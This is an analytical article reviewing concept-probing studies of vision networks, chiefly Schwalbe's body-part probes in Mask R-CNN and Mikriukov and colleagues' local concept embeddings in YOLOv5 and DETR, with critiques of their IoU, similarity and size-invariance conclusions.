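Mikriukov and colleagues tested four resolutions on COCO objects. A resolution of 100 by 100 positions takes four times as much computation as 50 by 50, and 200 by 200 takes 16 times as much. The mean IoU changed little for most layers, but complete failures became rarer as the resolution increased. At DETR's third ResNet stage, the failure rate was 8.4 per cent at 50 by 50, 0.9 per cent at 100 by 100 and zero at 200 by 200. They suggest that some small masks lost all their marked pixels when shrunk, making an IoU above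 zero impossible. They chose 100 by 100 as a compromise.

Those tests used whole objects, and body parts are much smaller. On an 80-by-80 grid, each position covers 25 pixels of a 400-by-400 image, while the 180-pixel pedestrian's wrist dot covers only about 16. If the program samples one pixel per position, the dot has about a 36 per cent chance of disappearing. For a person 80 pixels tall, the smallest in the "far" category, the dot covers about 3 pixels and disappears 87 per cent of the time. The larger pedestrian's arm and leg lines would mostly remain, but they would be only about one position wide.

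A linear probe can avoid most of this loss. Bilinear enlargement computes weighted averages of neighbouring values, so summing the 256 channels with the probe's weights and then enlarging the total gives the same result as enlarging each channel before summing. At 400 by 400 pixels, with 2-byte numbers, enlarging first takes 82 MB per photograph, while summing first takes only 0.32 MB. Schwalbe's 2021 probes already summed first, which made it practical to compare masks at full resolution even for wrists and eyes.

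## What the probes found in Mask R-CNN

With the improved training settings, Schwalbe trained probes for leg, arm, foot, hand and eye on the outputs of Mask R-CNN's four ResNet stages and four pyramid levels. She also trained probes for the same parts on five layers of AlexNet and four of VGG16, both classifiers trained on ImageNet. She used the COCO body-part masks to train all the probes.

Cross-validation on the cached layers tested only how the choice of training photographs affected the results. Schwalbe used a single downloaded copy of each network, so a second Mask R-CNN trained from different starting weights might give different results.

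### Scores by body part

Schwalbe judged the scores convincing for every part, except for hands and feet in the two classifiers. Mask R-CNN scored clearly higher than both. The 2021 study presents these scores as graphs, but Schwalbe's thesis gives figures for Mask R-CNN from a later experiment, in which the probes trained with unweighted cross-entropy instead of the Dice loss. The thesis also covers EfficientDet D1, a compact detector trained on COCO. For each part, the table shows the set IoU at the layer that scored best with the standard cut-off of 0.5:

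| Part | Mask R-CNN, cut-off 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, tuned cut-off | EfficientDet D1, cut-off 0.5 | EfficientDet D1, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.436 | 0.296 | 0.340 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.326 | 0.246 | 0.310 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.330 | 0.242 | 0.305 |
| Ankle ("foot") | 0.132 | 0.210 | 0.059 | 0.142 |
| Wrist ("hand") | 0.119 | 0.184 | 0.069 | 0.150 |

The probes do locate the parts, since these scores are far above those of an all-white mask, which marks every pixel as the part. If a person fills the height of a 400-pixel image, each arm is a line about 139 pixels long and 10 wide. The two arms then cover 1.7 per cent of the image, so an all-white mask would have an IoU of 0.017. For the two eye dots, it would have about 0.001.

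It is harder to tell how precisely they do so. A probe that marked a thigh's full width would score about 0.326, the tuned score for legs, so that score may reflect the limits of the stick-figure masks as much as those of the detector.

The eye has the highest score, although it is among the smallest parts and IoU is usually lower for small parts. One possible reason is that the dots marking the two eyes almost touch. Adults' eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, and each dot is 4.25 centimetres wide on a person 1.7 metres tall. A single band across both dots would have an IoU of about 0.63, so a probe could score 0.424 by finding the upper half of the face, without separating the eyes.

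Later layers generally scored higher than earlier ones, which Schwalbe takes as a sign that body parts are relatively complex concepts. The thesis reports the same trend in DeepLabV3, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. For legs, a late layer had an IoU of 0.42 and an early one 0.12. For shoulders, the scores were 0.35 and 0.07.

The thesis also concludes that small parts tend to score best at earlier layers than large parts. The two detectors in the table offer little support for this. In Mask R-CNN, eyes, ankles and legs all scored best at the third ResNet stage, and wrists and arms at the fourth. In EfficientDet, ankles peaked one block before legs, but wrists and arms again peaked at the same block. Even a clear pattern would be ambiguous, because earlier layers have finer grids, which help with small parts regardless of what the network represents.

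The wrist probe's IoU of 0.119 is also surprisingly high because the fourth stage has a grid as coarse as P5's. If the images were again 400 pixels wide, a probe could hardly reach that score on people the size of the 180-pixel pedestrian. The score probably comes mostly from close-ups, whose larger dots contribute most to set IoU.

### Why Mask R-CNN scored higher

Schwalbe suggests that body parts may require larger networks. However, the 2021 comparison does not isolate the effect of network size, because Mask R-CNN also differs from the two classifiers in its task, training data and input resolution.

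A network does not need to be large to represent limbs, though size might help with the smallest parts. EfficientDet D1 has only about 6.6 million parameters, compared with Mask R-CNN's 44.4 million, but its tuned scores reach 92 per cent of Mask R-CNN's for arms, 95 per cent for legs and 68 per cent for ankles. This makes size a weaker explanation for Mask R-CNN's results, even though Mask R-CNN is larger than the classifiers in the layers the probes use. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters and AlexNet about 61 million, but most of these are in the final layers, which the probes don't use. Their convolutional layers have only about 15 million and 2.5 million.

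The number of channels may also contribute. Mask R-CNN's best scores come from ResNet stages with 1,024 and 2,048 channels, whereas the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG16 have 256 and 512. A probe on a layer with more channels has more weights to fit. The heads take their features from the pyramid, but none of the best scores comes from a pyramid level, each of which has 256 channels. The table may therefore overstate how easily the heads could detect a part using a weighted sum of those features.

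Training data is a more promising explanation. Mask R-CNN learned to outline people in COCO photographs, while very few of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of people. Features for arms and legs would therefore have helped AlexNet and VGG16 much less in their training on ImageNet.

Schwalbe's thesis shows how much the choice of training data can matter by comparing two copies of SSD, an older detector, both with a VGG16 backbone. One was trained on computer-generated street scenes made for KI-Absicherung, and the other on real photographs from a driving dataset by Audi. Schwalbe trained probes for both on about 19,000 COCO samples. Probes on the copy trained on generated scenes scored 1.2 to 1.7 times as high on all six parts tested, with 0.28 against 0.20 for legs and 0.25 against 0.15 for eyes. Architecture and task can't explain the gap, because both copies share them. The score of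 0.28 for legs also lies between Mask R-CNN's two scores for that part, so a detector built on VGG16 can come close to Mask R-CNN on legs.

Schwalbe concludes from the same comparison that better detectors represent parts better, but the thesis contradicts itself. According to the figure's caption, the copy trained on Audi's photographs performs about 1.5 times as well at detection, yet that copy has the lower part scores. If the caption is correct, the better detector represents parts worse. Even if the caption is wrong, two networks are too few to establish a correlation.

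Input resolution probably matters most for small parts. A wrist dot 4.5 pixels wide in Mask R-CNN's input is only 2.5 pixels wide in the classifiers' 224-pixel input. In the last layers, all three networks have grids with 13 or 14 positions in each direction, so the grids are not the cause there. To measure the effect of lost detail, a researcher could shrink the photographs to 224 pixels, enlarge them again and rerun the probes on Mask R-CNN.

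Schwalbe suggests that noisy labels and low resolution may explain the classifiers' poor scores for hands and feet. Noisy labels cannot explain why Mask R-CNN did better, because the masks for all three networks come from the same keypoints. Its advantage most likely comes mainly from training on people, with resolution adding to it for the smallest parts.

### Similarity between body parts

Schwalbe also compared the concept vectors for different parts within each layer. No pair had a negative cosine similarity. "Hand" was closely related to "arm" and "foot" to "leg", while "eye" differed most from the other parts.

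This is what a safe pedestrian detector should do, according to Schwalbe's thesis. Arms and legs can suddenly reach out and enlarge the space a person occupies, whereas an eye stays close to the centre of the head. Schwalbe therefore expects the vectors for limbs to be more similar to each other than to the vector for the eye.

However, the closest pairs of vectors are exactly the pairs whose masks overlap, so the way the masks are drawn could produce the same pattern. The mask for "arm" includes the wrist dot that serves as the mask for "hand", so every hand pixel is also an arm pixel. "Foot" and "leg" overlap in the same way, but an eye dot normally shares no pixels with that person's arms or legs.

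A simplified calculation gives an idea of how large this effect is. With least-squares fitting, a probe's weights are additive, so that training on the union of two separate regions gives the sum of their two vectors:

w_arm = w_wrist + w_rest

The wrist dot makes up about 5 per cent of an arm's mask. If the two vectors on the right were perpendicular, with lengths proportional to the regions' areas, the cosine similarity between "arm" and "wrist" would be 0.05/√(0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.05. The probes don't use least squares, but this suggests that shared pixels alone add very little to the similarity.

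The hand's proximity to the arm could matter much more. The 180-pixel pedestrian's arm is about 62 pixels long and spans about two positions at the fourth ResNet stage, so the wrist may take up one of them. If w_wrist and w_rest are perpendicular and equally long, the similarity rises to 0.71. A coarse grid could therefore make "hand" and "arm" look closely related even if the network represented them quite differently.

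Coarse positions are unlikely to be the full explanation, because Schwalbe found that the vectors for different parts became less similar in later layers, where the grids are coarser. If coarse positions were the main cause, similarity should have risen. The similarity between arms and legs is also better evidence than that between arms and hands, because the arm and leg masks share no pixels by design, although hands often hang beside the hips.

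Schwalbe takes the lack of negative values to show that no two parts are mutually exclusive. This doesn't follow, because an eye and a leg almost never occupy the same position in a photograph, yet their vectors don't point in opposite directions. A simpler explanation is that every probe has to distinguish a part of a person from a lot of background. If each vector were the sum of a shared "person" direction and an equally long direction specific to the part, all perpendicular to one another, every pair would have a similarity of 0.5, even if the parts had nothing in common beyond belonging to people.

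Training the probes only on pixels inside people's outlines would remove the benefit of the "person" direction. COCO's keypoints would also allow a direct test of whether position or appearance matters more, by checking whether the vector for "elbow" is closer to the one for "hip", which is often nearby in the image, or "knee", another bending joint.

### Near and distant people

To test whether the representation of a body part depends on size, Schwalbe trained probes for all three networks on people of every size, then scored the probes separately on people who were far away, at middle distance and close up. The only differences she found between these groups were the ones she expected, since set IoU penalizes errors on small parts more heavily.

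The study does not calculate how large those expected differences are. A typical "far" person is about 110 pixels tall in a 400-pixel image, so their wrist dot is 2.8 pixels wide. A typical "close" person is 389 pixels tall, and their dot is 9.7 pixels wide. If the dots are treated as squares, a sideways error of one pixel would lower the IoU to 0.47 for the far person and 0.81 for the close one. An error of two pixels would lower it to 0.17 and 0.66. But if the probe's errors grew in proportion to the person's size, the IoU would be the same for both. Almost any observed difference is therefore consistent with some assumption about the errors, and a moderate bias against distant people could easily go unnoticed.

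A better test would use the same people at two sizes. A researcher could shrink close-up photographs and pad them until the people fall into the "far" category, then score the same probe on the original and shrunken versions. This would keep pose and visible body parts the same.

For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe also trained probes on one size category at a time. If a network used separate directions for near and distant arms, a probe trained only on distant people should score higher on distant people than one trained on people of all sizes. But restricting the training data sometimes lowered the score, which is good evidence that each classifier uses at least part of the same representation across sizes. However, the specialised probes had fewer photographs and, with at most five passes through the data, fewer weight updates, so some may have been undertrained.

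Schwalbe then compared the vectors themselves. In the best layers, the vector for each size had a cosine similarity of over 0.7 with the vector trained on all sizes, and the vector for far people differed most. Two random vectors in a 256-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so a value above 0.7 could not plausibly occur by chance. But a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the vectors could still differ substantially.

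Chance is also the wrong baseline here, since the all-size probe trained on the same people as the three specialised ones. Suppose its vector is simply the sum of three equally long vectors, one per size, and that each pair of these has a similarity of r. Each of them then has a similarity with the sum of

√((1 + 2r)/3)

If the vectors for the three sizes were unrelated (r = 0), each would still have a similarity of 0.58 to the all-size vector. A similarity of 0.7 requires an r of only about 0.24. The vectors for different sizes could therefore be quite different from one another and still all be similar to the all-size vector.

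Direct comparisons between sizes avoid this problem. Schwalbe's thesis reports that far and close vectors were consistently the least similar pair, though their similarity was still high. To interpret these values, we would also need to know how similar vectors for the same size category are across training runs. A similarity of 0.7 between sizes would indicate only a small difference if retraining alone lowered similarity to 0.8, but a substantial one if retraining lowered it only to 0.99.

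Finally, Schwalbe used a least-squares fit to approximate each all-size vector as a weighted sum of the three size-specific vectors. The best sums never had a similarity above 0.95 with the original. Three random vectors in 256 dimensions would reach only about 0.11, so the size-specific vectors capture most of the all-size vector. But even at a similarity of 0.95, the best sum misses about 10 per cent of the all-size vector's squared length.

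Schwalbe thinks training a probe on a single size may lose some information. Schwalbe adds that the three categories don't cover all the training data and that more varied examples may let a probe learn more. Random differences between training runs could have the same effect, because no combination of the other vectors would reproduce them.

Schwalbe concludes that all three networks' representations are "mostly" independent of size. For AlexNet and VGG16, this is reasonable if "mostly" means that near and distant parts share a large component. For Mask R-CNN, the conclusion rests only on the all-size probes, because Schwalbe tested size-specific probes only on the two classifiers. The all-size probes' scores show that a single direction is useful at several sizes, but the detector could still have a better direction for distant arms.

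The monitoring module in the emergency-brake example may need only one probe that works at every distance. For that use, the probe's performance on distant people matters more than whether the set IoU penalty explains that performance. If the grid is too coarse to locate a distant head, the monitor will miss it even if the network represents near and distant heads identically.

### Larger kernels and reliance on texture

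A Net2Vec probe reads one position in the activation map at a time. If the values at that position depend on only a small area of the photograph, the probe might recognise an arm from the texture of skin or cloth rather than from its shape. Schwalbe had met this problem in an earlier study of a small traffic-sign network, which her thesis includes. In the layer she examined, each position could depend on at most 18 by 18 image pixels, and no single position was enough to distinguish a "3" from a "5". She solved this by giving the probe a larger kernel, so it read a block of 4 by 3 positions at once.

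For each body part, Schwalbe chose a kernel that covered the part's expected size. A leg's kernel covered 0.3 by 0.1 times the average height of a person in the same size category, and an eye's covered 0.04 by 0.04 times that height. For a person 112 pixels tall in a 224-pixel image, the leg's area is about 34 by 11 pixels. Covering it takes a 3 by 1 kernel on VGG16's last convolutional layer, where positions are 16 pixels apart, and a 9 by 3 kernel on a layer where positions are 4 pixels apart.

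The larger kernels improved some scores but rarely changed which layer was best. The thesis describes the benefits as not significant, and Schwalbe concludes that larger networks don't need the larger kernels. She also prefers the single-position probe because kernels of different shapes produce vectors of different lengths, which can't be compared.

This result rules out a serious lack of context, at least in AlexNet and VGG16, but does not rule out reliance on texture. If skin texture is enough to find arms in COCO photographs, both probes may depend on it, and a larger kernel adds little. The test also changes nothing for small parts on coarse grids. An eye on the 112-pixel person, for example, needs only a 1 by 1 kernel, the size used in the original probe.

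Schwalbe did not run the test on Mask R-CNN, where the concern may be greater. The thesis cites Luo and colleagues, who studied the effective receptive field, the part of the receptive field that substantially influences an activation-map pixel. They found that this region's width grows only with the square root of the network's depth, and even more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input past its layers and add it to the output. Mask R-CNN's ResNet backbone has skip connections, while AlexNet and VGG16 don't. Positions in its middle layers may therefore contain less context than its depth suggests.

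### Scale in other vision networks

Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) studied size more directly in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*. They fitted regression models to predict an object's scale from a layer's output in networks trained on ImageNet, using the boxes in PASCAL VOC to measure scale. Their research group, MedGIFT, reports in a summary, *Paper on scale invariance in deep learning accepted in MAKE journal*, that information about scale peaks in deep layers and that the networks become invariant to scale only in the final ones.

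This seems to conflict with Schwalbe's claim that networks use a common representation for different sizes from early layers onwards, but both can be true. Suppose a layer has two channels, one for "arm" and one for size. A nearby arm gives (1, 0.9) and a distant one gives (1, 0.1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and an offset of −0.5 has a total of 0.5 for each arm, so it marks both. A second probe with weights (0, 1) can read the size from the same layer. The layer's output therefore varies with size even though the same direction represents "arm" at both sizes.

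The thesis describes a test for this situation, which checks whether the vector for a part is perpendicular to the vector for the property that should not affect it. Schwalbe chose other methods for size partly because size isn't a yes-or-no property and would need a different kind of probe. Graziani and colleagues used regression as such a probe. Fitting a regression to person height in Mask R-CNN and comparing its direction with the one for "arm" would test this more directly than comparing IoU scores across size categories.

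*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) examines individual channels in a smaller relative of Mask R-CNN's backbone. It gives examples of scale-invariant channels in two intermediate blocks, comparing each channel at the block's input and before and after the skip connection's addition. These examples support the idea that some invariance appears well before the final layers, but they come from a classifier, and a few selected channels don't show how common the property is.

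*A Practical Guide to CNNs and Fisher Vectors for Image Instance Retrieval* (2015) tested a different kind of robustness, measuring how well the network OxfordNet could match photographs of the same scene after the query image had shrunk. The first fully connected layer lost little accuracy until the image was a quarter of its original width and height, then declined steeply. The last pooling layer declined more gradually but was worse at telling scenes apart for most of the range. Shrinking the whole photograph before it is resized for the network mainly removes detail, so we can infer little from this test about people who fill different shares of the picture.

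Schwalbe's own later work comes closest to replicating the Mask R-CNN results. In her thesis, she measures how well probes locate body parts in EfficientDet, SSD and DeepLabV3, but her size experiments cover only the original three networks.

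## When one vector is not enough for a concept

Each of the probes on Mask R-CNN reduced a body part to one vector. Such a vector can locate a concept well without showing how the network represents it. Suppose a layer has two channels, with values of (2, 0) on nearby cars, (0, 2) on distant cars and (0, 0) on everything else. A probe with weights (1, 1) and an offset of −1 outputs 1 for both kinds of car, so it marks every car correctly. The same probe would work equally well on a layer that gave (1, 1) for every car, although that layer would not distinguish nearby cars from distant ones.

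Comparing the vectors of two concepts has a similar weakness. If "car" and "truck" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the network might represent every truck somewhat like a car, or it might represent pickups exactly like cars but lorries quite differently.

Training many probes on random subsets of the photographs is unlikely to reveal such varieties, because the other photographs in a subset would nearly always outweigh the rare ones. Mikriukov and colleagues, in their work on local concept embeddings, consider 100 photographs, 10 of which show a rare variety. A random subset of 10 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least seven of the rare ones.

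### One vector per photograph

Mikriukov and colleagues therefore used the same one-photograph probes they had used to compare the layers of YOLOv5 and DETR. These probes have no offset, and each probe's vector is a local concept embedding. A few hundred photographs of cars give a few hundred vectors to compare.

They group these vectors in two ways. One is hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that increase within-cluster variance the least when combined. This produces a tree, which a researcher can cut at different heights to get more or fewer clusters.

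The other method first compresses the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points as a set of bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. Mikriukov and colleagues tried 1 to 40 clouds and chose the number with a criterion that balances closeness of fit against the number of clouds. The clouds can overlap, so they can show two concepts sharing a region. However, UMAP distorts distances, so a gap in the two-dimensional picture may not exist in the layer.

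Mikriukov and colleagues mainly used 3,212 masks from 2,382 COCO validation photographs, covering 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals. They added 2,147 masks from PASCAL VOC 2012 and 165 photographs of capybaras, which they describe as unseen by the networks. They tested two detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR), two convolutional ImageNet classifiers (MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet) and two transformer ImageNet classifiers (ViT and SWIN).

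### Segmentation compared with Net2Vec

A local vector only has to work on its own photograph. To get vectors that apply to new photographs, Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the local vectors, either within each cluster or over the whole concept. For the two detectors, the mean IoU on COCO was:

| Vector | YOLOv5, block 6 | YOLOv5, block 14 | YOLOv5, block 20 | DETR, third ResNet stage | DETR, second encoder layer | DETR, last encoder layer |
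|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, on its own photograph | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average of best-matching cluster | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Average of all local vectors | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Net2Vec | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Best single filter | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The local scores are an upper limit for the averages, but they are weak evidence that a layer represents the concept. For a 400-by-400-pixel photograph, the third ResNet stage has 625 positions and 1,024 channels. A linear probe therefore has more weights than positions to fit, so it can usually reproduce any mask on that grid, including a meaningless one. Fitting local vectors to randomly placed masks would show how much of the 0.75 comes from this flexibility.

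The cluster averages beat Net2Vec at five of the six layers. We would expect this if concepts have several varieties, but the comparison may be unfair. If the best-matching cluster was chosen using the labelled mask, the cluster averages had several attempts at each photograph and Net2Vec had only one.

Averaging all the local vectors did much worse than Net2Vec. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using this gap to judge how compactly a network represents a concept, since the two methods should score about the same if the local vectors are similar. But the gap also arises because each local vector only had to separate an object from the background of one photograph, whereas Net2Vec trained against all the backgrounds at once.

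### Near and distant cars

When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors for "car", they found three sub-concepts in both detectors: near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers they found only near and middle-distance cars. They suggest this is because ImageNet's photographs mostly show one large object, and because the classifiers' deeper layers are too coarse for distant cars. Vectors for "person" also grouped by distance, and by pose, activity, clothing and background, with small clusters for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing.

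The evidence for these sub-concepts is mostly visual. Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to cut the tree and showed example masks for each cluster. They didn't measure how closely the clusters follow the size of the car, or whether the same three clusters appear when the cut is moved.

The result seems to conflict with Schwalbe's conclusion, based on AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN, that body-part representations are mostly independent of size. Both could be true because the concepts and networks differ. A nearby car shows wheels, windows and door handles, while a distant one may cover only a few positions in the activation map. The surroundings of near and distant cars also differ, and a local vector depends on surroundings much more than a vector trained on thousands of photographs does.

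The measures differ too. Schwalbe used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, whereas the clustering used Euclidean distance, which doesn't. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 units apart, but without an offset they mark the same pixels. If the vectors for distant and near cars differed only in length, the clustering could separate them even though their cosine similarity was 1. Repeating the clustering with cosine distance, which Mikriukov and colleagues mention as an alternative, would rule this out.

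Both findings could hold even for the same concept, network and measure if the vectors for near and distant cars share a direction and vary around it. Suppose the vectors for near cars cluster around (1, 0.3) and those for distant cars around (1, −0.3). The two centres have a cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other and 0.96 to their average, (1, 0). By Schwalbe's measure, the representation would look largely independent of size. But if the individual vectors stay within 0.1 of their centres, a clustering algorithm will easily separate the two groups, because the shared first value that raises the cosine similarity cancels out when the algorithm computes distances.

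One could check this directly by training ordinary probes on near and distant cars in DETR and comparing the probes' directions, or by fitting local vectors to arms in Mask R-CNN and sorting the vectors by the person's height.

### Confusion between cars, buses and trucks

To measure how far concepts overlap, Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors of all categories together and computed purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. On COCO, purity peaked at 0.48 for DETR (second encoder layer) and 0.43 for YOLOv5 (block 14), so more than half the vectors were in clusters where another category was the most common. On PASCAL VOC, which has simpler scenes, the same layers reached 0.68 and 0.56. Animals and vehicles mostly formed separate clusters, but categories within each group were mixed. For instance, capybara vectors were sometimes clustered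 with bear vectors.

Mikriukov and colleagues also treat the number of clusters as a sign that single vectors are too simple. The numbers don't support this for COCO, where the detectors had about 18 clusters for 19 categories. The program stopped splitting a cluster that was over 80 per cent one category or held less than 5 per cent of the vectors, so it could easily miss small varieties.

For each vector, a retrieval test ranks all the others by distance and checks whether the nearest ones belong to the same category. For the top five, the mean average precision was 0.73 in DETR's second encoder layer and 0.65 in YOLOv5's block 14. It was higher for people (0.92 and 0.86) than for vehicles (0.68 and 0.62).

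In DETR's last encoder layer, this score fell to 0.39, although Net2Vec located objects slightly better there. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the later encoder layers specialise in particular detections and contribute less to general features. Alternatively, the last layer may have a strong direction that separates objects from background. Local vectors for a car and a cow could then both rely on that direction, because neither vector has to separate cars from cows.

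The final measure, separation, divides the smallest distance between a concept's vectors and those of any other concept by the average distance among the concept's own vectors. A low value means that at least one vector is very close to another concept:

| Concept | YOLOv5 | DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Bus | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Car | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Cow | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Cat | 0.14 | 0.22 |
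| Person | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Bicycle | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Zebra | 0.56 | 0.73 |

Cars, buses and trucks had low separation in all six networks. Cows had low separation in YOLOv5 but not in DETR, so some overlaps depend on the network.

Separation uses the smallest distance, so a single pair of vectors can determine it. Mikriukov and colleagues found regions of COCO photographs that annotators had labelled as both car and truck. Two nearly identical masks give nearly identical vectors, which would bring the score close to zero even if all other cars and trucks were far apart. They also found that the label "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, and they propose splitting it. Both problems are in the labels, so low separation doesn't necessarily reflect a fault in the detector. It also doesn't show that the detector mistakes trucks for cars, which Mikriukov and colleagues consider possible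 but did not test.

### Outliers

To find unusual examples, Mikriukov and colleagues added up each vector's distances to all the others for the same concept. The photographs with the largest totals included a capybara whose mask covered only its outline, blurred cats, and animals next to other animals. Some of these have labelling errors that a person can correct, and others may be difficult cases for the network. No one has tested whether detectors fail more often on these photographs.

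One outlier was a photograph labeled "person" that showed only a hand, and its mask contained a single object part. The large distance hints that separating a hand from its background takes different features than separating a whole person does, although an unusual close-up background could also explain it.

### Whether retraining gives the same vector

Local vectors can also differ by accident, sometimes by a lot. Mikriukov and colleagues turned 1 per cent of a photograph's pixels black or white and fitted the vector again. Its correlation with the original averaged 0.59 in YOLOv5's block 14 and 0.40 in DETR's second encoder layer. When they added faint random noise to every pixel instead, the correlation stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. They describe the vectors as robust, but a correlation of 0.40 when the object and its mask have not changed is a reason for caution about small clusters.

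*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) tested vectors trained on many images, with each vector trained 15 times from different starting conditions. The detectors were YOLOv5, an SSD with a VGG backbone, and a Faster R-CNN with a small MobileNetV3 backbone, and the concepts were legs, head and torso. The paper also tested three classifiers.

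The probes gave one answer per image, as in TCAV, and came in three forms. The 3D form has a weight for every channel at every position. The 1D form first averages each channel over all positions, leaving one weight per channel, and the 2D form averages over the channels, leaving one weight per position. The stability score multiplies the average cosine similarity between runs by the average F1 score for telling the concept from the others. At the best layer for each form, it was:

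| Detector | 1D | 2D | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |

The 2D form did badly mainly because it discards the differences between channels, so it could not tell the concepts apart. The 3D form often could, but its vectors varied from run to run. At one YOLOv5 layer its F1 score was 0.941, but the similarity between runs was only 0.664, an angle of about 48 degrees. With only 80 training images per concept, many different vectors can fit the labels, so a probe can be accurate without its direction being meaningful.

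For the 1D form, similarity between runs was 0.86 to 0.98 across YOLOv5's layers and 0.92 to 0.97 across SSD's. More training images made the vectors more stable, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 60 per concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied a different source of variation, the random images that TCAV contrasts with the concept. They found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, so using four times as many would roughly halve the standard deviation. Random images need no concept labels, so adding more is an easy way to make a vector more stable.

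Schwalbe's probes also have one weight per channel, so the 1D results are the most relevant to them. If her probes were equally consistent, starting conditions alone wouldn't explain a similarity as low as 0.7 between the vector for one size and the vector for all sizes. But her size-specific probes were also trained on different photographs, and the 15 runs don't account for that.

The stability test was also easier than locating body parts in ordinary photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues used an automatic method to find image patches that produced common patterns in YOLOv5, chose the ones that looked like legs, heads and torsos, and pasted one to five of them onto random noise. Patches selected this way are likely to suit YOLOv5, and there was no realistic background to confuse with the concept.

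### Local vectors for object parts

The experiments with local concept embeddings used whole objects, and applying the method to parts would be harder. An arm of the 180-pixel pedestrian covers about 16 positions at P2, so a local vector's 256 weights would be fitted with only about 16 positive examples. A wrist would supply one or two. With so few examples, a small error in the mask could change the vector considerably.

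Photographs with several people add a further problem, because Mikriukov and colleagues fit one vector per photograph, not one per object. If one person is near the camera and another is far away, both contribute to the vector for "arm", but the near person has more influence because their arms cover more pixels. Distant arms would get their own vector only in photographs with no one near the camera. Fitting one vector per person would avoid this, but it requires masks that separate people, and the other people's arms would have to be removed from the photograph or they would count as background.

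The background also affects every local vector. The vector from an image of a cat on a sofa distinguishes that cat from that sofa. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for vectors similar to one from a cat beside a monitor, they mostly found vectors from other cats near screens. A cluster of "arm" vectors from photographs of surfers might therefore reflect the sea as much as the arms.

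## Whether the probe reads the part or its surroundings

Even a probe trained on many photographs can rely on the background, if the same kind of background keeps appearing with the object. Suppose every photograph of a fox shows it on grass. A probe for "fox" could rely partly on the grass and still score well on new photographs, because those also show foxes on grass. It might miss a fox crossing a road.

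Pixel labels only partly prevent this. The grass around the fox counts as background during training, so a probe that marked all grass would get a low IoU. But an activation-map pixel on the fox also contains information about what is nearby, because its receptive field extends past the fox's outline. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and another for grass in the neighbourhood, and we compare two probes:

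| Position | Fur | Grass nearby | Probe using both (fur + grass − 1) | Probe using fur (fur − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox on grass | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Grass without a fox | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Fox on a road | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

In the usual photographs, where the fox is on grass, both probes mark the fox and leave the grass unmarked, so their scores are identical. When the fox is on a road, only the probe that doesn't rely on grass finds it.

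The problem is worse for probes that give one answer per image. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained such probes for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet-50 classifier. For each object, it collected images without the object in which the probe wrongly detected it, then trained a second probe to recognise those images. The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, yet it classified 74 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept.

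The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary probes rely heavily on misleading cues. This is less convincing, because the second probe was trained on images where the ordinary probe had made mistakes. Selecting images this way would produce some similarity whatever the ordinary probe had learned.

They also replaced the backgrounds of the test images. Accuracy fell from 85 to 57 per cent for whole-image probes with one weight per channel. It fell less, from 73 to 61 per cent, for probes trained on masks, which are closer to Net2Vec. Even so, less than a quarter of the mask-trained probes' positive evidence came from inside the object's mask. But the test added up evidence from the entire image, whereas a Net2Vec probe decides separately at each position.

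### Replacing the backgrounds

Schwalbe and colleagues tested Net2Vec probes directly in a 2025 study. They probed two detectors (YOLOv5s and DETR) and five classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN), but not Mask R-CNN. They used 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNetS50, a subset of ImageNet with object masks. All the concepts were whole objects, such as foxes, trains and people.

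Using the masks, they cut out each object and gave it a new background in one of three ways:

- **Pasted scenes:** They took photographs from Places205, a collection sorted by type of scene, such as kitchens and highways.
- **Patchworks:** They divided the background into eight irregular cells and filled each with a piece of a scene.
- **Generated images:** They used a text-to-image model, Würstchen, to make backgrounds such as jungles, deserts and outer space.

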